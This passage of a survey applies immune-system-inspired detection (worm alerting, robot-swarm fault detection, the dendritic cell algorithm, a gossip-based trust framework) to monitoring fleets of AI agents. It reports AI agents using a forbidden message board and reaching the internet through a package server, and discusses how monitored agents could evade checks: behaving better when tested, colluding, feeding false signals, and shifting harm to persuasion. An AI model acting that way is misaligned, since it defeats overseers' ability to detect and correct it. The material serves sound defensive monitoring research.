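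Such a small number of detectors is enough because the worm attacks them as it spreads. A worm that picks its targets at random will hit about 1,000 susceptible machines, on average, before it hits a detector. The alert then takes about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all vulnerable machines, and the infection grows by a quarter or a third in that time. That brings the total to roughly 1,300 machines, or just under 2% of Slammer's 75,000.

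By this calculation, the method would fail if a worm avoided the detectors and so set off no alert, or if it spread several times faster and infected more machines before the alert arrived. In the simulations, protection weakened when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, when checking an alert took a second, or when 10,000 machines were infected at the start. These conditions were all at least several times worse than in the real outbreaks. The tests with real software used a chain of only five machines, so all the evidence for containment at scale comes from simulation.

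In an AI fleet, this approach would limit resource-intensive monitoring to a small fraction of agents, but only if the same fault reaches many agents one after another, as when a malicious web page misleads each agent that visits it. If one agent in 10,000 fails for a reason specific to it, detectors on other agents can't provide an early warning.

### Two updates that disabled healthy machines

On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee released an update that misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. Computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Staff often had to repair them one by one, because a machine without a network connection could not download the fix.

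McAfee attributed the error to a recent change in its testing. In a notice prepared for customers, the company explained that the tests had left out the combination of Service Pack 3 and one version of its main business product. IBM's procedure of checking each signature against thousands of uninfected programs would have caught the error if the collection had included the affected version of the file. Harmful detectors can get through the thymus in the same way, when its examples of self are incomplete.

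McAfee estimated that the update affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, but a count of customers gives little idea of how many computers stopped working. The false-positive rate per file was probably tiny, because the update misjudged one file among the many thousands on each computer. But every computer of that type had the same file, so they all failed together. Because the errors were correlated, an average false-positive rate would not have revealed the danger of this autoimmune failure. McAfee promised stricter testing of updates that touch critical system files, and a list of known good system files for its software to check before acting.

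The failure at CrowdStrike, another security company, on July 19, 2024 was much larger and had a different kind of cause. CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sent it small files describing new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, one type of description had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing one. The July 19 file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a twenty-first value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

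A program that checked new files before release also expected 21 values, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines but more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. Many kept crashing when they restarted, so someone had to delete the file from each one by hand.

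This was a crash and not a false detection, because the software had not judged anything on those machines to be malicious. A false-positive rate would therefore not have included the risk. A watcher with deep access to an agent's machine can do harm by failing, and an operator has to test for such failures separately.

CrowdStrike had already been releasing new versions of its software in stages and letting customers stay a version or two behind, but neither safeguard covered the files describing attacks. The company has since begun releasing those files in stages too, and has given customers more control over when they receive them. It also added a check that the number of values matches the number of fields, and another that stops the software from reading past the end of its data.

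Both faults spread from a center, but replacing the center with peers would not have removed the danger. If every machine runs the same software, an alert that triggers a fault in it can spread from peer to peer just as well, and probably faster. Vigilante's alerts reached nearly every vulnerable machine in 2.5 seconds, while CrowdStrike had 78 minutes to notice its mistake. Vigilante limits some of the damage because it checks alerts in a virtual machine, so a message that crashes the vulnerable program during the check crashes only that copy. The check would not contain a fault in the program that builds the filters. Diversity among the machines would help, as in LISYS.

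### Provoked alarms and staged releases

Attackers can also try to provoke a defense into blocking harmless activity. Vigilante's main protection against this is that a machine acts on and forwards only alerts that pass the check. Each machine also ignores duplicates and limits how many alerts it checks from each neighbor, so a flood of false alerts cannot occupy it completely. Costa and colleagues simulated infected machines that constantly sent fake alerts, with the limit on checks turned off. The infection still stayed below 5% when one susceptible machine in 1,000 was a detector.

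IBM's tests against uninfected programs and McAfee's list of good files offer a different protection, because they can prevent a harmful response no matter who or what caused the alarm. An operator of AI agents could likewise list actions that watchers may never block without a person's approval, and could also limit how much of the fleet the watchers can stop in an hour. An attacker could use up this limit with false alarms before starting the real attack, so reaching it should alert a person immediately.

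A staged release limits the damage from honest mistakes and provoked ones alike. The operator sends a new rule to a small group first, waits to see whether anything breaks, and then sends it to the rest. If a fault affects a share *s* of machines, the chance that a randomly chosen first group of *n* machines includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fault affects one machine in 200, a first group of 100 machines has only a 39% chance of including an affected one, while a group of 1,000 has a chance of more than 99%. The group also has to resemble the rest of the fleet, and a person or program has to notice when its machines fail. A crashed machine cannot report the problem, so the operator should treat a missing report as a warning.

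Waiting also gives a real threat time to spread. Slammer doubled every few seconds, so a response delayed by an hour would have been useless. CrowdStrike's file described attack techniques rather than a fast-spreading worm, so the same delay would probably have harmed its customers little. One way to reconcile speed with caution is to spread an easily reversible response at once, such as pausing one kind of action, and release permanent rules in stages. Even a reversible pause has drawbacks, though, as it did with pH.

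### Evidence that one AI agent could check for another

Opening a forbidden file is the kind of AI agent misbehavior closest to what Vigilante can prove. If the file server signed each log entry with a cryptographic key that no agent could reach, a watcher could send the signed entry to its peers. Each peer could then verify the signature and check the entry against its own copy of the access rules. The peers would have to trust the file server but not the watcher. If several agents shared a login, as OpenAI's did, the peers would know that someone had broken the rule but not who.

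Some other kinds of misbehavior leave evidence that a peer can test. If an agent has damaged software, a watcher can send a test that the old version passes and the new one fails. If an agent has published a password, a peer with access to the login system can check whether it works, ideally on a system where logging in does no harm.

A replay like Vigilante's would suit instructions planted in a web page. A peer could show the page to a sealed-off copy of an agent that has a dummy password and tools with no real effect, and see whether it tries to send the password out. But language models' behavior varies from run to run. If the page misleads an agent in one run out of five, a single replay would usually miss it, while ten replays would catch it 89% of the time. Ten runs of an agent take far longer than the 10 to 75 milliseconds of Vigilante's check, and slow checks were among the things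 that weakened protection in the simulations. A capable agent might also realize it is being tested and behave better than usual.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify. A peer could compare the statement with the web page, but it would need to understand the text, so its verdict would be less certain than a signature check. A person could still verify the verdict quickly from the same evidence.

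Peers can check a Vigilante alert by replaying it, but they can't check an accusation that an argument is misleading this way. Every sentence in the argument may be true, and the deception may lie in what the agent left out. Whether it misleads anyone also depends on what the reader already knows. Another model can give its opinion, but that opinion could itself be a misleading argument from a compromised watcher. Peers could give more weight to watchers with a good record, for instance by sharing reputations through gossip, but they would then have to trust the sender, which Vigilante made unnecessary.

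The same limit applies to evidence about motives. A failed test proves that an agent's code is broken but not that the agent broke it on purpose, which a developer who suspects sabotage needs to know. A peer also cannot check a pattern across the fleet, such as the rise in refunds, without every agent's figures.

An operator could therefore let alerts with checkable evidence trigger automatic action across the fleet, and send the rest to a person or a central reviewer. An agent that adapted to this would have a reason to cause harm through persuasion instead of files and passwords.

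## Robot swarms that find their own faulty members

Vigilante's machines acted on a warning only if they could check it, but much misbehavior leaves no evidence that can be checked this way. A peer can still compare an agent with the others around it. *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System* (Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues, 2013) used this idea to find faults in robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that work without a leader. Each robot watches its neighbors and judges whether any are behaving abnormally. It starts with no description of normal behavior and comes to accept whatever behavior is common around it.

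### From behavior to cell counts

*To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological* (Tarapore, Lima and colleagues, 2015) simplified the method and tested it in larger swarms. Each robot describes a neighbor's behavior with six yes-or-no features. The first two record whether the neighbor has had other robots nearby for most of the last 45 seconds, one for robots within 30 centimeters and the other for robots between 30 and 60 centimeters away. The next two record whether it has covered more than 5% of the distance it could have covered in that time, and whether it is moving now. The last two record whether it has abruptly changed how fast it turns, one while other robots were in range and the other while none were. A robot traveling in a group might have the string 111110, and one that has stopped by itself might have 000000.

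The robot then runs a small simulation of immune cells called the *crossregulation model*. Immunologists use the model to explain how regulatory T cells, the kind that kept Sakaguchi's mice healthy, stop the immune system from attacking the body. In the model, *effector cells* promote an attack on a target, and *regulatory cells* suppress effector cells that have a similar target. Both are T cells, and they multiply only while attached to a *presenting cell*, which displays the target and has room for three T cells. In the robot, the targets are the behavior strings, and each string gets presenting cells in proportion to the number of neighbors that show it.

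Let *E* and *R* be the numbers of effector and regulatory cells for one behavior. They change over time as follows:

d*E*/d*t* = π<sub>E</sub> × *E*<sub>active</sub> − δ × *E*

d*R*/d*t* = π<sub>R</sub> × *R*<sub>active</sub> − δ × *R*

The first term is growth and the second is death, and both cell types die at the same rate δ. The growth rate π<sub>R</sub> is 70% of π<sub>E</sub>. An attached effector cell is active only if neither of the other two places on its presenting cell holds a regulatory cell. If regulatory cells fill a share *r* of all places, the probability of this is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>. An attached regulatory cell is active only if at least one of the other two places holds an effector cell. If effector cells fill a share *e* of all places, that probability is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup>.

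Regulatory cells therefore depend on the cells they suppress. When a behavior is rare, it supports so few effector cells that the regulatory cells die out, and the effector cells then take over. When a behavior is common, both kinds survive, and the regulatory cells outnumber the effector cells if there were enough regulatory cells at the start. The robot tolerates a behavior if *R* is greater than *E*.

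Suppose a robot watches ten neighbors, nine traveling in a group and one stopped. With the published settings, and both populations starting at 10, the equations settle at the values in the first and last rows of this table. The middle row shows the result if a second robot also stopped. The values can be fractions because they are densities.

| Neighbors showing the behavior | Regulatory cells | Effector cells | Verdict |
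|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 0.3 | tolerated |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | tolerated |
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | abnormal |

The 2013 paper compares the method to a majority rule with some margin of error, but under the 2015 settings a behavior needs surprisingly few neighbors to count as normal, only two of the ten.

Cells also react, more weakly, to behaviors similar to their target. If two strings differ in *H* of their *l* features, the strength of the reaction is

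θ = e<sup>−*H*/(*cl*)</sup>

where *c* is 0.15. With six features, the reaction falls to 33% of its full strength when one feature differs and to 11% when two do. A lone robot is therefore tolerated if it differs from a common behavior in just one feature, and flagged if it differs in two or more.

This matters because healthy robots doing the same thing rarely have identical strings. Tarapore and colleagues compared the crossregulation model with a simple count that flagged any string shared by too few neighbors. With 15 features instead of six, the simple count accepted healthy robots only 64% of the time in the median run. The crossregulation model's median performance was up to 53% higher. Exact matching would have the same problem with any detailed description of an AI agent's behavior.

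### One faulty robot among many healthy ones

The 2013 simulations used 20 robots that gathered, dispersed, flocked or followed a moving landmark. One robot had a simulated fault that made it drive in a straight line, wander at random, circle or stop. A robot counted as abnormal when most of its ten nearest neighbors judged it abnormal. In 14 of the 16 combinations of task and fault, the swarm detected the faulty robot for more than half of the time in the median run.

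Most of the misses happened because the fault was hard to see. Dispersing robots wander at random when they are alone, so a faulty robot that always wandered looked much like the rest. When a faulty robot drove in a straight line, flocking robots often joined it.

When no robot was faulty, the swarm accepted its members more than 97% of the time on average in every run but one. In that run, 18 robots had gathered in one place and two in another, and the larger group flagged the other two, which were unusual but healthy. Tarapore and colleagues suggest giving flagged robots a further test suited to their task.

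The 2015 simulations used 20 to 100 robots. Swarm size made little difference, except that a circling robot was easier to miss inside a large crowd. The swarm accepted healthy robots between 98.2% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the task, but a typical 25-minute run with 20 healthy robots still had 15 separate false alarms. Requiring ten seconds of uninterrupted abnormal verdicts cut this to a median of 0.5. In a test where one robot changed its behavior partway through, the requirement also raised the median detection delay from 11.6 to 26.7 seconds, and in three of the 20 runs the robots never detected the change.

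Half a false alarm per run is excellent for 20 robots, but at the same rate per robot, a fleet of 10,000 would have about 600 an hour. These errors did no harm in the simulation because the robots only reported their verdicts, but a system that removed every flagged robot would steadily lose healthy ones.

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) used a more realistic simulation. It modeled 20 e-pucks, small wheeled robots that can sense one another only within a meter, and added noise to their sensors and motors. Because each robot could observe another only briefly and unreliably, neighbors voted twice, first on what they had seen and then on whether it was abnormal. The simulation included seven faults, which affected the wheels, the sensors for nearby obstacles and the sensors for locating other robots.

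On the four simple tasks, the swarm detected five of the faults 89% of the time on average. It did worse when the obstacle sensors always read zero (55%) and when the locating sensors gave wrong positions (32%). A faulty robot sometimes behaved normally because it wasn't using the broken sensor or because its neighbors moved out of its way. An AI agent with a hidden flaw would be equally hard to detect until a task exposed the flaw.

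Detection took 51 seconds on average when the robots' clocks agreed and 127 seconds when they did not. The swarm accepted healthy robots 97% to 99% of the time. That range includes a foraging task in which robots had different roles at the same time, so the method doesn't require every robot to do the same thing.

*Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) extended this work from simulation to real machines. Seven mobile robots performed three standard swarm tasks with faults in their sensors and motors. They reliably detected faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behavior during operation. Seven robots are too few to show how the method would work in a large fleet, but the result makes it less likely that the earlier successes were a product of the simulator.

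### When the whole swarm changes at once

A fixed profile of normal behavior fails when normal behavior changes. For example, installing a new C library made almost every program on a computer look abnormal to pH. Comparing each robot with its neighbors largely avoids this problem, because the standard changes as the swarm's behavior changes.

In the 2015 simulations, all the robots switched from gathering to another behavior and later switched back. They accepted one another as normal about as often as when nothing changed. The exception was a slight drop after a switch from dispersing back to gathering, when some robots had already formed groups and others were still on their way. In one version, all the robots stopped completely, and they accepted this as normal, although a single stopped robot had counted as faulty in the earlier tests.

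In some of the 2017 simulations, the robots switched behavior one at a time, up to 25 seconds apart. False alarms averaged 1% or less, but that average covers 20 robots over 25 minutes, so it would barely rise even if the swarm had flagged the first robot to switch for the whole 25 seconds it was alone. A change in the surroundings had a clearer effect, with false alarms rising briefly to 3% when the food source disappeared and the foragers had to go back to searching.

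### If the fault is common

The method's main weakness is that it assumes most of the swarm is healthy. If a shared software error had stopped every robot, the strings would have been the same as in the stopped swarm, and the robots would have accepted those too. The assumption always held in the simulations, which never had more than one faulty robot.

A simple calculation shows how soon the assumption starts to matter. Suppose that all faulty robots behave alike, all healthy robots behave alike, and the two behaviors differ in several features. Each observer watches ten robots chosen at random and flags a behavior only if exactly one of them shows it. If a share *f* of the swarm is faulty, an observer watching a faulty robot flags it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>9</sup>, because the other nine must all be healthy. An observer watching a healthy robot flags it with probability *f*<sup>9</sup>,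 because the other nine must all be faulty.

| Share of the swarm with the fault | Observers that flag a given faulty robot | Observers that flag a given healthy robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | almost none |
| 7% | 52% | almost none |
| 20% | 13% | almost none |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | almost none | 13% |
| 99% | almost none | 91% |

Most observers stop flagging the fault once about one in 13 robots has it. Across a wide middle range of faulty shares, they flag hardly any robots. When nearly the whole swarm is faulty, they flag the few healthy robots, so a system that removed flagged robots would remove the healthy ones.

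A stricter threshold would help in the middle range. If observers counted a behavior as normal only when more than half of the neighbors showed it, they would usually catch a fault that affected a fifth of the swarm. But they would also flag healthy robots with uncommon roles. In the foraging task, robots spent only 2% of their time collecting food and 6% signaling where it was, and a majority rule could easily treat both behaviors as faults.

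### A fleet of copies

Hardware faults such as broken wheels and dead batteries mostly affect robots one at a time, so it is often reasonable to assume that most of a swarm is healthy. That assumption is much weaker for AI agents that are copies of one model. If the model misinterprets an instruction, or an update introduces a fault, every copy may misbehave in the same way at the same time, in which case comparing the agents would reveal nothing unusual. Monitors built on the same model may also share the error.

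The method could have missed much of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. An agent that used the forbidden message board would have looked normal to any observer that saw another agent using it. In the earlier refund example, all the agents changed together, so none would have stood out. The center could detect the change only because it had a reference from outside the current group, the usual level of refunds.

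An operator could create such a reference by giving the fleet test tasks with known answers, comparing it with records from an earlier version of the model, or running a few agents built on a different model. For the stopped robots, a minimum distance that the swarm should cover in an hour would be enough. But someone has to specify what normal means, which the crossregulation method was designed to avoid, and an earlier version of a model may already have the same flaw.

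The reference can be quite rough, though, because it is only used to check the fleet's common behavior. Watchers can compare individual agents with their peers, while a person or program checks whether the fleet as a whole has moved away from the reference. A shared change then prompts a single check of whether the operator intended it, instead of thousands of alarms. After a planned update, the operator can set a new reference.

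If the operator stages a release by updating 1% of the agents first, the table suggests that 91% of observers would flag each updated agent whose behavior had changed noticeably. These alarms are useful to someone checking the update, but the observers shouldn't shut agents down because of them.

Tarapore and colleagues propose another check that could work without a healthy majority. A robot would compare its own sensor readings with what its neighbors report. If its wheels are turning but its neighbors detect no movement, something is wrong, however many other robots have the same fault. Similarly, a watcher could check an AI agent's report that its tests passed by running the tests.

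### Faulty is not the same as hostile

None of the simulated robots tried to avoid detection, but one that did could exploit the method in several ways. In the 2013 version, each robot computes its own behavior string, and its neighbors read it. In the 2017 version, observers estimate most of the behavior themselves, but three of the six features also depend on a turning measurement that the watched robot sends. A hostile robot could send false values. Two hostile robots could also avoid detection by staying close together and behaving alike, because the method treats a behavior as normal once two robots show it.

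The voting is also open to abuse. A robot in the 2017 design accepts its neighbors' lists of finished verdicts without recounting the votes, so one robot sending a false verdict could spread it through the swarm. Tarapore and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's detector could also break down and cause something like autoimmunity. They expect healthy neighbors to dampen the effect but did not test this.

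A later paper from the University of Stuttgart, *Antagonistic Behavior in Networks of Systems*, does consider hostile robots, which try to reach a target while hiding their intentions from the rest of the swarm. To detect them, it uses a neural network that recognizes normal actions from the shape of the area and the robots' positions. Hostile robots can't change this standard just by becoming more numerous, but they can still try to imitate normal behavior.

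## Danger signals and reputation: the dendritic cell algorithm and its use for AI agents

The robot swarms, LISYS and pH all treated rare or unfamiliar behavior as suspect. In the early 2000s, Uwe Aickelin and other researchers in Britain proposed that an artificial immune system should look for signs of damage instead.

### From unfamiliar to harmful

*The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (Aickelin and Cayzer, 2002) introduced Polly Matzinger's danger model to the field. In *Danger Theory*, Aickelin, Bentley and colleagues (2003) argued against relying on the distinction between self and nonself. Normal and abnormal behavior become harder to describe as a network grows, and both keep changing. Most unfamiliar activity is harmless, while some familiar activity does harm, as when an employee misuses legitimate access. Even experts sometimes mislabel behavior.

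The body faces similar difficulties. It tolerates food and gut bacteria, although both are foreign, and it changes over a lifetime without attacking its new tissue. The danger model explains this by the different ways cells die. Injured or infected cells burst and spill their contents, which act as danger signals, while cells that die on schedule break down in an orderly way and calm the immune system. *Dendritic cells* sense both kinds of death, and they also carry protein fragments from the surrounding tissue to T cells. If a dendritic cell has sensed mostly damage, it activates the T cells that match its fragments. Otherwise, it suppresses them.

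Immunologists were still arguing about the theory in 2003, but Aickelin and colleagues thought their software could succeed even if the biology was wrong. According to *Designing an Artificial Immune System inspired Intrusion Detection System* (2022), more recent research on the theory uses the term "damage" instead of "danger".

If pH had looked for damage, it would not have raised false alarms over the new C library, which broke nothing until pH responded. But a system that looks for damage can't detect an attack until some damage has happened. Aickelin and colleagues wanted signals that appear early in an attack, but not every attack produces them. The false tip to the Philadelphia police did not damage any computer. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server by May 26, but the server did not fail until July.

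Aickelin and colleagues also proposed *danger zones*. A watcher that detects danger would activate other watchers nearby, for example on web servers in the same part of a network. A fleet could use this to reserve resource-intensive monitoring for agents that share a machine or a task with an agent showing danger signals.

### How the dendritic cell algorithm works

Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer published the first version of the dendritic cell algorithm in 2005, in *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection*. The algorithm combines two streams of data. *Signals* are numbers that describe a computer's condition, such as how much network traffic it sends. *Antigens* are labels that identify what might be responsible for that condition. In most of the tests, an antigen is the identification number of a running program, and each system call the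 program makes adds a copy of that number to the stream.

*Dendritic Cells for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin, 2006) sorts the signals by what they indicate. A *known-threat signal* (*P*) is strong evidence of an attack. A *danger signal* (*D*) rises during attacks but sometimes also during ordinary use. A *safe signal* (*S*) indicates steady, normal operation. An optional inflammation signal amplifies the others.

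The program simulates a hundred or more dendritic cells. Each cell collects some of the labels and keeps three running totals. Greensmith, Aickelin and Twycross (2006), in *Articulation and Clarification of the Dendritic Cell Algorithm*, suggest weights based on laboratory experiments with real dendritic cells. Without inflammation, each new set of signals adds these amounts:

activity = (2*P* + *D* + 2*S*) / 5

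normal = *S*

threat = (2*P* + *D* − 3*S*) / 6

When a cell's activity total passes a limit, the cell stops collecting and compares its other two totals. If the threat total is higher, the cell is *mature*, and all its labels count as collected in a dangerous context. Otherwise the cell is *semi-mature*, and its labels count as collected in a safe context. The cell then empties itself and starts again.

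If *P* is 60, *D* is 50 and *S* is 10 during an attack, each second adds 38 to activity, 10 to normal and about 23 to threat. A cell with a limit of 100 stops after three seconds, with a threat total of 70 and a normal total of 30, so it is mature. In a quiet second with a danger signal of 5, a safe signal of 60 and no known threat, the threat total would fall by 29.

Each label's final score is the share of its appearances that came from mature cells. If a program's label appears 200 times and 160 of those appearances came from mature cells, the program scores 0.8. Cells can have different limits, so some cover a short stretch of time and others a longer one. Because each score combines many cells, a mistake by one hardly changes it.

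According to Twycross and Aickelin's *Information fusion in the immune system*, the design combines several signals because no single measurement reliably reveals an attack, each one is noisy, and the harm may appear an unknown time after its cause. The simulated cells are less independent than real immune cells because they all run on one machine and read the same signals, so an error in a signal affects every cell.

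The dendritic cell algorithm treats a program as suspect if it was active when the signals were bad. It never examines what the program does, so a harmless program can become suspect because of when it ran.

### Port scans, a web browser and a file server

Most early tests used *port scans*, in which a program contacts many addresses or services to find out what is running on a network. Intruders often run one before they attack. Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin ran a scan of about 1,000 addresses from a monitored computer, waited 30 seconds and then transferred a file. The known-threat signal was the number of "destination unreachable" errors, the danger signal was the number of packets sent per second, and the safe signal was how steady that rate was.

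With the best settings, the scanner scored 0.83 on average over ten runs and the file transfer scored 0.18. Halving the weight of the safe signal, which counts against a threat, raised the file transfer's score to 0.43.

The scan and the file transfer never overlapped, which made them easy to tell apart. *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (Greensmith and Aickelin, 2010) reports false positives when someone used other network services during a scan. *The DCA:SOMe Comparison* (Greensmith, Feyereisl and Aickelin, 2010) shows how this happens, using a monitored session of about two hours that included web browsing with Firefox. Firefox had low scores until the scan started. Its scores then rose along with the scanner's, because both programs were active while the signals were bad.

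The same researchers tried a self-organizing map, an established type of neural network, on the same data. Unlike the dendritic cell algorithm, it first had to learn from ten hours of normal activity. The two methods did about equally well and wrongly flagged the same programs. Since both matched programs to signals only by time, neither could have recognized that Firefox wasn't responsible. Agents that share a machine would have this problem constantly. When OpenAI's package server failed in July 2026, every job using it at the time would have looked responsible.

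A harder test came from Twycross, Aickelin and Whitbrook, in *Detecting Anomalous Process Behaviour using Second Generation Artificial Immune Systems*. They rebuilt realistic traffic for a file server from the records of a real one and arranged it into 40 scenarios of about 50 minutes each, half of them containing a successful attack. The signals were the server program's memory use and two counts of its open files:

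| Method | Attack scenarios flagged | Normal scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal value not seen in training | 100% | 100% |
| Dendritic cell algorithm | 100% | 83% |
| Negative selection on system calls | 90% | 60% |
| tlr3, which combines system calls and signals | 75% | 15% |

The dendritic cell algorithm caught every attack in the test but would have been useless in practice. Twycross and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not suit the algorithm, because the algorithm needs much more data and the recordings did not identify individual programs.

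Their own method, tlr3, did better by using danger as a second signal. It raises an alarm only when an unfamiliar system call occurs at about the same time as an unusual signal. The improvement came from the timing requirement, because every scenario contained some unusual signal, and requiring one anywhere in a scenario would not have removed any false alarms. The method also trains continuously, discarding detectors that match calls made under normal conditions.

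Even at 15%, a fleet of 10,000 servers would produce about 1,800 flagged scenarios an hour. Real servers would probably produce fewer, because the researchers had removed repeated sessions, which made the traffic more varied than usual.

### A weighted sum and a moving average

Stibor, Oates and colleagues showed in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (2009) that the algorithm's signal processing is just a collection of *linear classifiers*, which add up their inputs with fixed weights and compare the result with a threshold. The classifiers' decision boundaries are parallel, which the researchers considered a severe limitation.

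The formulas above illustrate the point. A cell is mature if its threat total exceeds its normal total, which means that (2*P* + *D* − 3*S*) / 6 is greater than *S*, where the letters now stand for everything the cell has added up. This simplifies to

2*P* + *D* > 9*S*

Every cell applies the same inequality. The cells differ only in how long they add up the signals before applying it, so a hundred cells compute the same weighted sum over windows of different lengths.

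A weighted sum also lets one kind of evidence cancel another. With these weights, a known-threat signal at its maximum of 100 has no effect if the safe signal averages 23 or more. An attacker who can keep the safe signal high may therefore hide even from a detector that recognizes the attack.

A weighted sum cannot detect some patterns. Consider an agent that looks up customer records to answer support requests. Many lookups are normal on a busy day, and few are normal on a quiet day. But many lookups on a quiet day could mean that the agent is stealing data, and few on a busy day could mean that it is inventing answers. No choice of weights for lookups and requests separates the two normal cases from the two suspicious ones. A designer could solve this by using the mismatch between lookups and requests as the danger signal, but this leaves the difficult part, working out how to combine the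 inputs, to the designer.

The algorithm's developers accepted much of the criticism. Greensmith and Aickelin co-wrote *Quiet in Class* (2011) with Gu, Feyereisl and others to find out which parts of the algorithm were useful. The team generated 100 artificial data sets in which a system switched between a normal and an abnormal state, with varying overlap between the two. They then compared the algorithm with a linear classifier that had learned its weights from examples.

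The trained classifier alone did worst because it classified each moment separately. The dendritic cell algorithm did better because it averaged over time. The trained classifier did best when the researchers added a simple average over a fixed number of measurements. This combination also beat a version whose averaging period varied with the strength of the signals, as it does in the dendritic cell algorithm. Gu and colleagues warned that replacing the algorithm's weak parts one by one might leave nothing of the original. They had not tested the benefit of using many cells or collecting labels, and artificial data with two simple states suits a linear classifier well.

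Averaging over time helps only if harmful events arrive together. In one of the 2006 tests, the algorithm had to separate 700 items of medical data into two classes. It made 57 errors when all of one class came before all of the other, but 349 when the order was random. Always guessing the larger class would have produced 240 errors. When an agent does one harmful thing in a long run of ordinary work, the sequence of its actions is much closer to the random order.

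### Who chooses the signals

People chose the signals in all of these tests, and they knew which attack they were looking for. "Destination unreachable" errors are a typical by-product of scanning unused addresses. In the comparison with the self-organizing map, one safe signal depended on the average packet size, because the researchers knew that this kind of scan reduces it to 40 bytes. For the file server, Twycross and colleagues recorded more than a dozen measurements and kept three that varied in interesting ways between normal sessions and attacks.

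Greensmith and colleagues deliberately misassigned the signals to measure how much the choice matters. Swapping the known-threat and danger signals made little difference. After they swapped the known-threat and safe signals, every program in every normal session scored 1.0, a false-positive rate of 100%. The safe signal was high whenever the computer was idle, so the algorithm treated an idle computer as one under attack. When they used the known-threat signal alone, three of the ten attack sessions gave no result, and in the other seven every program scored 1.0.

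Most of the work is therefore in choosing the signals. The algorithm does not need examples of normal behavior, which is an advantage over LISYS and pH, but someone must already know what safety and damage look like. For AI agents, a failed build or a sudden rise in deleted files is easy to measure, but a misleading argument is much harder to quantify. A language model could read the agents' messages and supply the signals, but then the model would be doing the detection and the cells would only average its scores.

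### Danger scores for AI agents

Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois Chicago took roughly this approach in their Bio-Autonomic framework, which they describe in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*. Besides doing its own work, each agent judges the peers it deals with, records how far it trusts each of them, and shares its opinions of them.

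After each interaction, a trained program called the *feature extractor* converts what the agent observed, such as a peer's text and response time, into safe, danger and known-threat signals. A prompt injection (planted instructions that try to take over an agent) would count as a known threat, and nonsensical text or abnormal use of a software interface as danger. All agents use the same extractor.

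The agent adds the signals to three counters for that peer, *C*<sub>S</sub>, *C*<sub>D</sub> and *C*<sub>P</sub>. When their sum passes a threshold, it computes a danger score *k* and resets the counters:

*k* = (*w*<sub>D</sub>*C*<sub>D</sub> + *w*<sub>P</sub>*C*<sub>P</sub> − *w*<sub>S</sub>*C*<sub>S</sub>) / (*w*<sub>D</sub>*C*<sub>D</sub> + *w*<sub>P</sub>*C*<sub>P</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*C*<sub>S</sub>)

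The weights *w* set how sensitive the agent is to each signal. The score runs from −1, when all the evidence is safe, to 1, when none of it is. Each counter belongs to one peer, so the framework does not have to infer from timing who was responsible, as the original algorithm does.

The score then changes the agent's trust in the peer. The agent keeps a tally α of good evidence and a tally β of bad evidence, and its trust *T* is the good share:

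α increases by σ(−*ck*), and β increases by σ(*ck*)

*T* = α / (α + β)

Here σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *c* sets how sharply the agent reacts. The two increases add up to 1, so each assessment adds one unit of evidence, split between good and bad.

A peer with α = 9 and β = 1 has a trust of 0.9. If the counters reach 2 for safe, 3 for danger and 2.5 for known threats, with weights of 1, 1 and 2, the danger score is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. With *c* = 5, α rises by about 0.05 and β by about 0.95, so trust falls to 9.05 / 11, or about 0.82.

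An agent uses both numbers when it decides what to do. It chooses the action with the highest value of

expected benefit − λ × *f*(*k*) × (1 − *T*)

where λ is its caution about risk, and *f*(*k*) can be simply *k* when the score is positive and zero otherwise. An alarming message from a trusted peer therefore discourages the agent less than the same message from a stranger.

Agents spread their opinions with a *gossip protocol*, in which each member repeatedly exchanges information with randomly chosen peers. Each agent keeps a table of reputations. At regular intervals it picks a peer, receives that peer's table and averages the two:

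new score = (1 − *w*<sub>g</sub>) × own score + *w*<sub>g</sub> × peer's score

The weight *w*<sub>g</sub> is often 0.5. When an agent interacts directly with a peer, it replaces the peer's score in its table with its own trust value for that peer.

### What the tests found

Darabi and colleagues tested the framework on programming, mathematics, translation, judging text quality and a cooperative cooking game. They used ten language models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all from 2024 or earlier.

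In one test, each message had a 20% chance of corruption, such as swapped words or an added "not". With GPT-4o, performance fell by 4.8%, and the system recovered 93.4% of the loss. A score of 100 would fall to about 95 and return to 99.7. Of the four other frameworks tested, the best lost 21.6% and recovered about a fifth of it. None of these four was designed to withstand faulty agents, so the comparison mainly shows that having some defense helps.

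Another test replaced one agent with a bad one, either malicious and misleading or merely prone to errors. The best evidence for the trust system comes from an experiment of this kind with GPT-4o and a single malicious agent, in which the researchers removed parts of the system:

| Version | Runs that identified the malicious agent | Runs in which it hijacked the group's decision |
|---|---|---|
| No trust record | 18% | 65.4% |
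| Direct trust only | 73% | 15.2% |
| Direct trust and gossip | 94% | 1.5% |

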